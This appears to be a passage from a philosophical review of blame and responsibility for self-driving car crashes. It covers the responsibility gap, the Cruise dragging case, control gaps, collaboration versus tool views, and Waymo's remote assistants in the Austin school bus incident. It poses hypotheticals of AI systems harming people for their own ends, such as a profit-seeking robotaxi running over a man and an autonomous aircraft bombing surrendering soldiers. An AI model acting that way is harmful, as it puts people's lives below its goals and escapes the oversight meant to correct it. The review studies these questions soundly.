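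They then imagine two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive around the man, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs him over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit. It has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching, and in the same lane it runs the man over for the same reason. If Travis is ruthless, it is hard to see why Tesber isn't.

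The paper holds that an agent is to blame for an act if the act is explained by a desire for something bad or by the lack of a desire for something good. It argues that Tesber has desires on most theories of what a desire is. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring something about, Tesber desires profit. It also does if, as the philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder hold, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. (On this theory, a car whose software stops learning before it goes on the road may have no desires.) Whether Tesber has desires is really open only if desires are dispositions to feel something.

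For Tesber to be blameworthy, its lack of a desire to avoid killing people must also explain what it did. An absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing was a realistic possibility. Crops can fail because the rain did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth, even if eternal life would have saved the crops. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could realistically have had the missing desire, since a programmer could have given it one. A toddler could not have had such a sophisticated desire, so toddlers are not blameworthy on this account.

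This reply makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend on how easily someone else could have built it differently, which seems more like a reason to blame the programmer. The authors accept that the programmer may also be to blame. They reject the comparison with manipulation, arguing that a ruthless man is ruthless whatever made him so, even if his history makes it unfair to punish him. It seems right to call him ruthless, but it is less clear whether doing so blames him or only accurately describes a dangerous character.

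Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to few real crashes. In 2016 Google's car wrongly predicted what a bus would do, and the Tesla's sensors did not detect a truck. Neither crash resulted from a preference for saving time. A human driver who misjudges a bus may be careless, but has not shown the contempt for life that Travis did. A closer match to Travis would be a car whose designers had trained it to accept more danger to pedestrians in exchange for shorter journeys.

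### Why a car is not like a company

People already blame companies, which are one kind of artificial agent. When they say that a company lied or polluted a river, they do not always mean that a particular employee did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be an agent in its own right, because its procedures can produce decisions that none of its members support.

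Suppose three directors will release a driving system only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and they vote on each condition separately. One thinks it is unsafe, another that it is illegal, and the third that it is unprofitable. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the system, although every director thinks it should not. In this sense, the decision belongs to the company rather than to any one director. List has suggested that AI systems could be responsible in a similar way.

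In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) compare companies with autonomous machines. Both have what they call enablers, such as designers and regulators, who make it possible for them to act. An important difference is that only a company also has operators, the members who directly make and carry out its decisions. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take as a working assumption that companies are moral agents and machines only minimal ones.

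That assumption has some support, because the company's operators can respond to moral reasons on its behalf. Any of the three directors could say that the system will kill people, and the others could understand and change their votes. A robotaxi's decision about whether to pull out involves no one who could do this. Semler adds that a company contains conscious beings even if it is not conscious itself, so it is not an example of a moral agent with no consciousness anywhere in it.

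David Copp has argued that when a company does wrong and all its members have good excuses, the company itself must be to blame. The same argument applied to a car whose makers and passengers all have excuses shows at most that it would be convenient if the car could recognise moral reasons, because a lack of other culprits cannot give it that ability.

### What blame and punishment could achieve

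Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask whether blaming a machine would be useful, which is separate from whether the machine deserves it. They go through the purposes blame serves among people and check which it would still serve when directed at a machine, such as a self-driving car that puts speedy trips ahead of pedestrians' safety.

Retribution cannot justify punishing a vehicle, because it requires harm to the guilty party. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, since only a being that values freedom is harmed by losing it. Altehenger and Menges agree that a car probably has no painful experiences, and they see no reason to think that blame would frustrate its desires. List proposes that AI systems could have assets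 or insurance to pay fines and compensation. That would help the victims, but the cost would fall not on the car but on the people who fund the assets or pay the premiums.

Blame could still change how the car behaves. Engineers could review people's complaints and adjust its priorities, or the car could learn from the complaints directly. It might even respond to criticism better than people do, since it would not get defensive or blame someone else. But blame would then serve only as feedback, which a neutral bug report could provide just as well.

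The remaining purposes do not require the car to respond. By condemning what it did, people can protest that pedestrians deserve better, signal that they care about pedestrians' safety, and start a conversation about how cars should drive. Altehenger and Menges compare this to condemning American slaveholders, who are dead and cannot answer. But when we condemn the slaveholders, much of what we are saying is that they were moral agents who could have known better, and we cannot say that of the car.

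People can make the same protest to the car's manufacturer, which can explain its choices, apologise and change the software in every car it has sold. Véliz warns that blaming algorithms would excuse the people who design and deploy them, and encourage recklessness. Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame machines, which other reasons may outweigh. Those other reasons probably do outweigh it when there is a company to blame.

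### Could anyone wrong a car?

Someone who slashes a robotaxi's tyres wrongs its owner, and perhaps a stranded passenger. They also wrong the car only if they set back interests of its own. Formosa and colleagues hold that such interests require consciousness. The being must either feel things as good or bad, or at least be consciously aware that its interests are going well or badly. An imaginary being that feels no pleasure or pain might still have this awareness. A tyre-pressure warning registers damage but meets neither condition, and there is no evidence that the damage matters to the car.

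Most writers, including Véliz, have assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders call an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic" because nothing could affect it. Formosa and colleagues disagree, arguing that a future machine might weigh moral considerations well enough to count as a limited moral agent and still have no conscious experience. People could then damage it or switch it off without wronging it. Semler also accepts that such a machine is possible.

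Some philosophers would still treat a machine that behaved like this as a moral patient, in case it has experiences. If it had none, such a car would have moral duties to pedestrians, but their only duties concerning the car would be owed to its owner and other people.

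## The responsibility gap: the argument and its critics

Nobody can fairly blame today's cars for a crash, so any blame must fall on people or companies. Usually there is an obvious candidate, such as a driver who was texting or a mechanic who skipped a check. But some philosophers think machines that learn will cause harm for which blame seems fitting even though no human deserves it. They call this a responsibility gap.

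### The argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Learning machines sometimes do harm that nobody could have predicted and controlled.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the machine.
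4. Blame is nevertheless fitting for some of this harm.
5. So blame is sometimes fitting although nobody, human or machine, deserves it.

Matthias starts with machines that do not learn. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who follows it controls the machine and accepts responsibility for the results. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

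A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so no manual can describe everything it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. It isn't an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to try things that don't work. In a more serious example, a robot pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

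The argument depends heavily on whether "predict" means foreseeing a particular failure or estimating how often failures will happen. The lift's manufacturer may know quite well how often passengers will be stranded without knowing which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee against errors. But manufacturers of ordinary products have no such guarantee either, and people still hold them responsible for the risks they take. Waymo has a good idea of how many injury crashes to expect per million miles, even though it cannot know where the next one will happen.

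The argument also applies less clearly to cars than to lifts. Matthias worries most about machines that keep learning while they work, whereas a robotaxi's software may stay fixed between updates, so its maker can test the exact version that will go on the road. Such testing makes the car more predictable, but not fully. Matthias also points out that engineers cannot read a neural network's knowledge directly and have to infer it from tests, and no set of tests covers every street scene.

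Sparrow's example is a military aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. The programmers could not foresee this decision, because they built the aircraft to make its own decisions. The officer who sent it did not order the bombing, and nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft.

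Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, because an army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for a particular accident, but objects to weapons for which this would typically be the case and concludes that using them would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, concludes that society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

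Sparrow's reason for insisting on a culprit comes from the ethics of war, where people set out to kill, so it gives little support to the fourth premise when a car kills someone by accident. Matthias appeals more generally to our sense of justice, but he also describes a case in which justice doesn't seem to require a culprit. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss and society bears it. A defender of the argument has to explain why a robotaxi crash that nobody could have prevented is different.

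### Sharing the cost

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked who should be responsible when fully automated cars crash. They wanted to spare the manufacturers, because the threat of liability might discourage them from developing a technology with large benefits.

That leaves the users, who might be blamed for failing to step in. Nyholm summarises the reply that crashes would be so rare that it would be unfair to expect people to pay enough attention to prevent one. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard it as a form of defamation to blame someone for a death on the grounds that they had a duty to intervene, if they never had a real chance to do so.

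Users might also be responsible because they put other people at risk by using the car at all. Suppose that 100,000 people own the same model, and that each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a given year. About ten cars will injure someone that year, although their owners did exactly what the other owners did. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it would be unfair to hold only those ten responsible. They argue that all users should share the responsibility, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all create the same risk. If each injury cost $500,000, every owner would pay $50 a year.

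Under this proposal, no individual user deserves blame, but the users can be responsible as a group. Matthias might not see it as an objection, because he had already mentioned tax and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

The case for sparing manufacturers is weaker than the case for sparing users. An argument about incentives might justify limiting what a company has to pay, but it can't show that a company that skipped a safety test did nothing wrong. The proposal also works best when the user owns the car. A robotaxi passenger chooses little more than a destination, while the fleet company decides how many cars to run and earns money from every trip. It would be odd to tax the passengers but not the company.

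Compensation does not satisfy everyone either. The philosopher John Danaher observes that when an agent harms someone, people tend to want to punish an individual, even if the agent was a robot. Punishing the robot makes no sense, and if no human is fully responsible for what it did, there is no one they can properly punish. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and Nyholm expects that many people would find a tax or an insurance scheme insufficient to fill it.

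A retribution gap depends on people wanting to punish somebody, so it can exist even if the fourth premise is false and blame isn't fitting. That makes it harder to argue away than Matthias's gap. It is also a different kind of problem, because a strong wish to punish somebody is no evidence that anybody deserves it. Danaher warns that the gap may lead people to look for a scapegoat. In a car with a person in the driving seat, that person is the obvious candidate.

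People who work on automated vehicles do not seem to expect responsibility to disappear. In *'That's just weird'*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts about automated vehicles that decide to kill in a collision. One of the main themes was that humans will ultimately be responsible for how the vehicles behave. The hard part is determining which humans are responsible for a particular crash.

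### Four gaps and one crash

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems that they think the debate has treated as one.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | The outcome is so hard to predict or prevent that everyone has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The system is too opaque or complex for the people who build or use it |
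| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain and justify their decisions | Those decisions depend on software and data that private companies control |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Designers, managers or users do not see the duty, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it |

Matthias's gap is the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that even this gap can arise without a learning machine. How a car behaves can depend on its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, the road authority and the agency that licenses drivers. Each may have a good excuse for a crash that together they could have avoided. Large bureaucracies have long had this "problem of many hands".

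A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that the four do not always go together. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It braked, ran into her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the service, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

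The driver who fled is an obvious target for blame for the first impact, but it is less clear who is to blame for the dragging. Cruise told the federal road safety regulator in its recall report that after some collisions the software could make the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but a pedestrian could foreseeably end up under a car that has hit her, and somebody had to decide what the car would check before it moved again. If someone was negligent about that check, there was no culpability gap. The regulators directed their orders at the company and did not settle whether any engineer was at fault.

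As for moral accountability, the software's opacity did not prevent an explanation for long. Cruise's engineers could reconstruct what the car had done from its recorded data, and by November the company had recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

The public accountability gap was more serious. The Department of Motor Vehicles had allowed Cruise to carry passengers without a driver, and it owed the public an account of whether that was safe, which it could not properly give without knowing about the dragging. When it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, it said that the company had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole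 video but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud.

The same investigation found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. This looks like a gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't realise they have a duty from those who know it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, and Cruise may have had both. In a 2024 settlement with the federal safety regulator, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

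The case supports the claim that responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that has taught itself something unforeseeable. It also suggests that some gaps have little to do with AI, since a company that sold ordinary cars could have kept quiet about a defect in much the same way. But driving software made the regulator more dependent on the company, because there was no driver to interview and the company held the recordings.

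### Knowing the risk without knowing the outcome

Nyholm rejects the first premise, that people deserve blame only for what they could predict and control. Suppose someone chooses to use equipment run by a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that they can neither predict nor control it. If it hurts somebody, the user is responsible even though they could not predict or control what it did.

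Nyholm concludes that unpredictability excuses people only if it comes from significant agency in the machine. Sparrow might agree, since he also distinguishes autonomy from randomness. On his view, a fully autonomous agent acts for ends it has in some sense chosen, so nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But a robotaxi doesn't choose its ends. It has enough agency to find its own way across town, which is roughly as much as a dog has, and people hold owners responsible for letting a dangerous dog off the lead.

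The analogy with the randomising device is limited, because using the device is reckless, whereas putting a well-tested robotaxi on the road may be reasonable, particularly if it hurts fewer people than the drivers it replaces. The example shows that someone who knowingly takes a risk can be responsible for the result, but not that they deserve blame, since the risk may have been worth taking.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, challenge the same premise on different grounds. They call the focus on knowledge and control a red herring, because research in cognitive science shows that humans also have limited understanding and control of their own actions. An experienced driver brakes out of habit and may be unable to say afterwards what prompted it. If blame required full insight and control, many human drivers could not be blamed either. Matthias could set a lower requirement,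 but the lower it is, the easier it becomes to find an engineer or manager who meets it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the person to blame need not have had control at the moment of the crash. A drunk driver may be unable to react in time, but could have decided not to drive. The person to blame also need not be in the car. Someone who sabotages another person's car is to blame for the crash that follows. Similarly, when a self-driving car hits someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame. This also answers the worry that companies will use machines to escape blame, since people who set up a machine to do wrong for them are to blame for having set it up.

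### When nobody is to blame

People can be indirectly to blame only if they were at fault earlier. If the engineers took every reasonable precaution, they were not at fault, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks then reject the fourth premise because something terrible can happen without anyone deserving blame. A sober and careful driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes has had a tragic accident, and people do not usually look for someone to blame.

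It may feel different when software was driving because people imagine a human in its place. Sparrow does this when he says that a human who had bombed the surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the anthropomorphic mistake. A better comparison for a minimal agent is a toddler, who can do damage without any blame being left over for someone to take.

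The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, make a more cautious version of the point. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept robots on similar terms, provided society reduces the total risk, keeps each person's risk as small as possible, and demands a failure rate as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas the dispute about AI is largely over what reasonable care would be. Their objection seems right, but it is a reason to work out those standards rather than to expect that no one will ever be to blame.

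Another way to deny the gap is to say that it rests on a confusion about what responsibility is. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Tigard holds that once we clarify the concept, there is no gap to bridge. But when Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished the meanings of "responsibility", they found four gaps.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that a responsibility gap is impossible. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So if nobody is available to blame, blame is not fitting, and the fourth premise cannot be true together with the other three.

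This argument settles little. Someone who has gone bankrupt still seems to have a reason to repay a friend, even if they can't. More importantly, the argument depends on how one defines the gap. A survey of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), describes it as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories let us attribute and the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. Such a mismatch is not contradictory, since either the theories or the intuitions could be wrong. The examples of blameless accidents and distant culprits are stronger objections to Matthias's argument than the charge of incoherence.

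### From blame to control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, which remains even when the responsibility gap is gone. An agent has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have. Moral control is the responsiveness to moral reasons that makes something a moral agent. A minimal agent lacks moral control but can emulate it by behaving as if it had it. For example, a car that reliably stops for pedestrians emulates moral control without understanding why stopping matters.

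They measure the shortfall by risk. The drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to unacceptable risk, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The sober driver with the sun in her eyes does not have one, even though she hits someone. A control gap can therefore exist before anything goes wrong, whereas a responsibility gap cannot, because until then there is nothing to blame anyone for. On this account, all 950 cars in the Cruise recall probably had a control gap before one of them dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

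Some critics have taken this to mean that a machine is good enough once it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks disagree. They argue that we might forgive human drivers for getting tired, because tiredness is part of being human, but still refuse to forgive a comparable flaw in a machine whose makers could have removed it.

From this they derive a duty of moral control, the duty to make sure there are no control gaps. They call it a second-order duty because its purpose is to enable the agent to meet its other obligations, such as not hitting people. A machine that is only a minimal agent cannot have duties, so the duty falls on its enablers, who include designers, manufacturers, regulators and the authorities that maintain the roads.

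The enablers can close a control gap by giving the car more control or by reducing the amount it needs. Each can be done in two ways:

- **Secure moral agency.** If the car were a moral agent, it could respond to moral reasons itself. Nobody knows how to build such a car.
- **Provide meaningful human control.** People who understand the system can help it to emulate moral control.
- **Use safety engineering.** Some barriers prevent an accident, such as a check for a person under the car before it moves off. Others limit the damage, such as an airbag.
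- **Use social control.** Laws and other rules can restrict where, when and how the car operates.

In the Cruise case, the recall was safety engineering and the permit suspension was social control. Neither had to wait for anyone to decide which individual deserved blame. This is an advantage of thinking about control, because a dangerous car should come off the road whether or not its designers have a good excuse.

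The account leaves open the difficult question of what counts as "unacceptable". Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not say how much safer a car would have to be. They also move too easily from control gaps to blame, holding that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, who are in principle to blame for it. But a car might have a dangerous flaw that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Its makers would then have to fix the flaw, but they would not be to blame for it.

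### What the term could still mean

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, recommends splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed, and it calls for changing the system's design or oversight. The first concept brings back what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks had set aside a year earlier, when they treated the difficulty of tracing blame through a complicated system as separate from the deeper problem philosophers had in mind.

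The shallower problem may matter more for cars. Little of the original argument holds up. Blame requires only that someone took a risk they knew or should have known was unreasonable, not that they predicted the particular crash, and companies have plenty of statistics about their risks. Harm alone also does not make blame fitting. The third premise holds, since current cars cannot be blamed, but it creates a gap only when combined with the other premises.

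The best remaining candidate for a true gap is a fatal crash that results from many small lapses by people in different companies, where no single lapse is bad enough to deserve serious blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call this an accident, or trace it to whoever should have coordinated the work. One of those answers will often be right, but when several independent firms contributed and none was in charge of the others, it may be hard to believe either that the death was just bad luck or that one of the firms was to blame.

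To an outsider, such a crash can look just like one in which a single manager ignored a warning. Telling the two apart requires test records, internal messages and recordings from the car, nearly all of which belong to companies that might be at fault. In San Francisco, the Department of Motor Vehicles found out about the dragging only because another agency brought it up.

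## Is the vehicle a partner or a tool?

Several people shape how an automated vehicle drives, and which of them should answer for a crash depends partly on how they relate to the vehicle. Nyholm thinks they work with it as the senior members of a team. The philosopher Köhler thinks they use it, much as a police officer uses a dog.

Nyholm starts with two examples of a small child watched by a parent. A child who plays with its toys because it wants to is acting on its own. But if the child rakes leaves because the parent told it to, and the parent checks that it does this properly, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work.

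Like the child with the rake, an automated car always pursues goals that other people give it, under the supervision of somebody who can stop it, take over or change its software. Nyholm concludes that the car has only collaborative agency, whereas even a small child can also act individually. If he is right, people who worry about a responsibility gap are mistaken in treating the car as an independent agent that nobody controls, and should instead ask who is in charge of a joint activity.

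### Who is in charge?

Nyholm models the partnership on a bank robbery that an adult and a child commit on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is responsible, because the adult started the robbery, managed it, and is the only fully responsible agent of the two. The partner who does most of the work is therefore not necessarily the one to blame.

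Nyholm then describes two cars. The first drives in "autopilot" mode, supervised by a person who would take over if needed. This person has the adult's role, so Nyholm holds them responsible, just as Tesla held its customer responsible after the fatal crash of May 2016. The second car's makers monitor its performance and keep updating it so that it drives as they think it should, which gives them the adult's role. This fits the Google crash of February 2016, after which the company accepted some responsibility and promised new software.

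The comparison with the robbery works less well for the Tesla. Unlike the adult in the bank, who chose the crime, the man in the Tesla chose a trip and had no say in how well the sensors could detect a truck. Nyholm's case also assumes that the person is really supervising, which is doubtful with a Level 2 system because watching one is so monotonous. Tesla, too, promised to improve its cars, so both the driver and the maker can be supervising the same car.

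Nyholm recognises this problem. When a private owner rides in a car that the manufacturer still updates, the owner sets the end, the company determines the means, and the car is collaborating with both. Nyholm does not try to settle who is then most responsible, but suggests five questions that would help:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the car driving?
2. Who can start it, take over from it, or at least stop it?
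3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
4. Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
5. Who understands, at least in broad terms, how it works?

Ownership and professional roles matter as well, since people can be responsible for things that they do not directly control.

### When the people are not on one team

In a reply to Nyholm, de Jong points out that one person may be able to stop the car, another may be able to update it, a third may be best placed to watch it, and the car may follow the driving preferences of a fourth. Suppose the car crashes halfway to the grocery store. The owner chose the trip and the company's software chose the route, but the owner and the company had no shared project, and each collaborated separately with the car. De Jong agrees that the car was not acting independently, but thinks there can still be a responsibility gap,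 because we can identify the humans involved without knowing how to divide responsibility among them.

One solution would be to name a commander in advance, such as the manufacturer's senior management. De Jong, drawing on Danaher, argues that many people will find it unfair to blame the managers fully for a death they could hardly have anticipated, but that if the managers get less blame, it no longer matches the harm. Spreading the blame over everyone involved is also difficult, because the shares have to add up to the right total and somebody has to trace each person's contribution through a network of suppliers with no clear hierarchy.

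Contributions are hard to trace, but the worry about the total wrongly treats blame as a fixed quantity to be divided. Two people who plan a murder together are each fully to blame for it, and when many small lapses add up to a death, nobody may deserve more than mild blame. De Jong is still right that Nyholm's questions produce a list of candidates but no way to rank them.

### What acting together requires

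Köhler has a more basic objection, which is that the car and the people are not acting together. Köhler does agree with Nyholm about who is responsible in the robbery and in both car cases, and accepts that the car pursues goals under supervision.

Philosophers of action generally agree that two friends who go for a walk together have a shared intention, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. Two well-known accounts do not help Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention have made commitments that oblige each of them to do their part, and only moral agents can have obligations. John Searle holds that each of them must have a "we-intention", which he regards as a basic biological phenomenon.

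Michael Bratman's account is the most favourable to Nyholm because it does not require moral agency or a biological brain. Suppose Anna and Ben are painting a house. On Bratman's account, they share an intention to paint it if three conditions hold:

- Anna and Ben each intend that the two of them paint the house.
- Each intends that they do so because of both of these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together. (The plans do not fit if Anna will only accept blue and Ben will only accept green.)
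- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Nyholm has in mind a team in which one partner has authority over the other. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to such teams. The subordinate must also intend to adopt the authority's orders as part of their own plan and to revise that plan to fit the orders. The authority must intend that the subordinate do this, and both must know that they have these intentions.

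Köhler argues that a car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to an address. Neither has to intend that they make the journey together. So a supervised agent is not necessarily acting together with its supervisor.

Current cars seem to fall well short of Bratman's conditions. Nobody has shown that a robotaxi has intentions in the full sense, although changing its route when the passenger enters a new destination looks a little like revising a plan to fit an order. It also has no evident need for an intention about what it and the passenger will do together. Common knowledge is even more demanding, because the car would have to represent what the passenger intends and what the passenger knows about the car's own intentions. It can predict that a pedestrian will step off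 the kerb without representing what the pedestrian intends or knows. Köhler does not rule out that a machine could meet all the conditions, but thinks most machines will not need to.

Nyholm could reply that "collaboration" has a looser sense here, in which one party need only pursue a goal that another sets and supervises. That is a reasonable way to use the word. But theories of responsibility for joint action are about people who share intentions, so Nyholm could not simply apply them to cars. The claim that the humans are responsible would need other support.

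### Responsibility for a tool that acts

Köhler finds that support in the ordinary rules for using things. Some of the things people use are agents, such as horses that carry riders and dogs that search for drugs. A police dog trainer has to prepare the dogs well enough for the job, make sure their handlers can control them, and warn the handlers about the risks. A handler has to protect bystanders and must not use the dog where the risk is too high. Köhler thinks the people who design and use AI systems have similar but stricter duties, because designers have much more control over how a machine turns out than a breeder has over a dog.

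On this view, the tool's agency makes no difference to who is responsible. If a task has a 5% chance of hurting a bystander, it does not matter whether someone does it with a dog or with a machine that behaves randomly. Like Nyholm, Köhler denies that unpredictability is an excuse in itself, since it would be reckless to send out an armed robot that nobody could predict.

The same account applies to the bank robbery. The adult is responsible for using the child as an instrument, whether or not the two also count as a team. The adult probably also wrongs the child, since the child, unlike a car, has interests of its own.

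Köhler also observes that Nyholm's five questions are the ones anyone would ask after an accident with a tool. So the questions can be useful even if the theory of collaboration behind them is wrong.

### What remote assistants do

A robotaxi looks more like a partner when it requests advice from a person than when it only follows its route. Several companies had already described these exchanges in general terms when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven of them for details in February 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless truck company Aurora that its assistants can only give information and advice, which a truck acts on only if it can find a safe way to do so.

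Waymo's reply, which the senator's office published with Interiano's, describes a similar system. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to whichever qualified assistant is free, as assistants do not monitor particular cars. An answer usually arrives within seconds, but the car can reject it, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before any answer arrives. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about 43 cars.

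Assistants also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings in March 2026 as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles get help from a person. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's assistants can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. The average one-way signal delay between car and assistant ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a maximum.

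The delays are probably less important than the report suggests. It cites research showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but a remote assistant who only gives advice takes seconds to look at the scene and answer, so another tenth of a second adds little. The delay would matter more when a Tesla employee is steering. The companies' refusal to disclose how often people help is more troubling, because without that figure nobody outside the companies can tell how much the driving depends on human judgement.

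Every company also told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in which a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

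Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. A missing licence seems unlikely, since the assistant was in Michigan and Waymo's policy on foreign licences concerns its overseas staff. An outdated picture would explain little unless the delay was very long, because the bus seems to have had its stop arms out the whole time. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

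Nyholm's questions have fairly clear answers in this case:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who supervised the car? | Waymo, which updates the software and logs every exchange with an assistant. No individual was assigned to watch the car. |
| Who could start it, take over or stop it? | Nobody could take over the driving. The assistant in effect restarted the car by answering "No". Waymo could have taken its cars off the road. |
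| Whose driving preferences did it follow? | Waymo's. The company designed the car to ask for help and determined how it would treat the answer. |
| Who was better placed to observe it? | At the time, the assistant, using whatever the car sent. Afterwards, Waymo, and the school district, whose bus had cameras. |
| Who understood it? | Waymo's engineers. The assistant would have had only general training in how the system works. |

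Most of the answers point to Waymo. The assistant matters for the second and fourth questions, but had only a brief part in the trip. De Jong's problem is less serious here than with a privately owned car, because the engineers and the assistant were all working on Waymo's service and so shared a project. Waymo can be responsible for how that service performs even if nobody has worked out each employee's share.

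Waymo insists that its assistants do not drive, but in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman points out that the company can truthfully say the car is "in charge" of the driving while a human performs some of it. The Austin case supports this point. SAE International counts watching the road as part of the driving task, and the car briefly relied on a person in Michigan to tell it whether a bus had its signals on.

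### Two verdicts on the same mistake

In the partnerships Nyholm describes, a human supervises the machine and can overrule it. In Austin, the car decided to ask the assistant and could have rejected the answer, so if the two were partners, it was not in Nyholm's sense. The assistant was more like a passer-by giving a driver directions than like the adult in the bank. Waymo had the adult's role, so on Nyholm's view it is mainly responsible.

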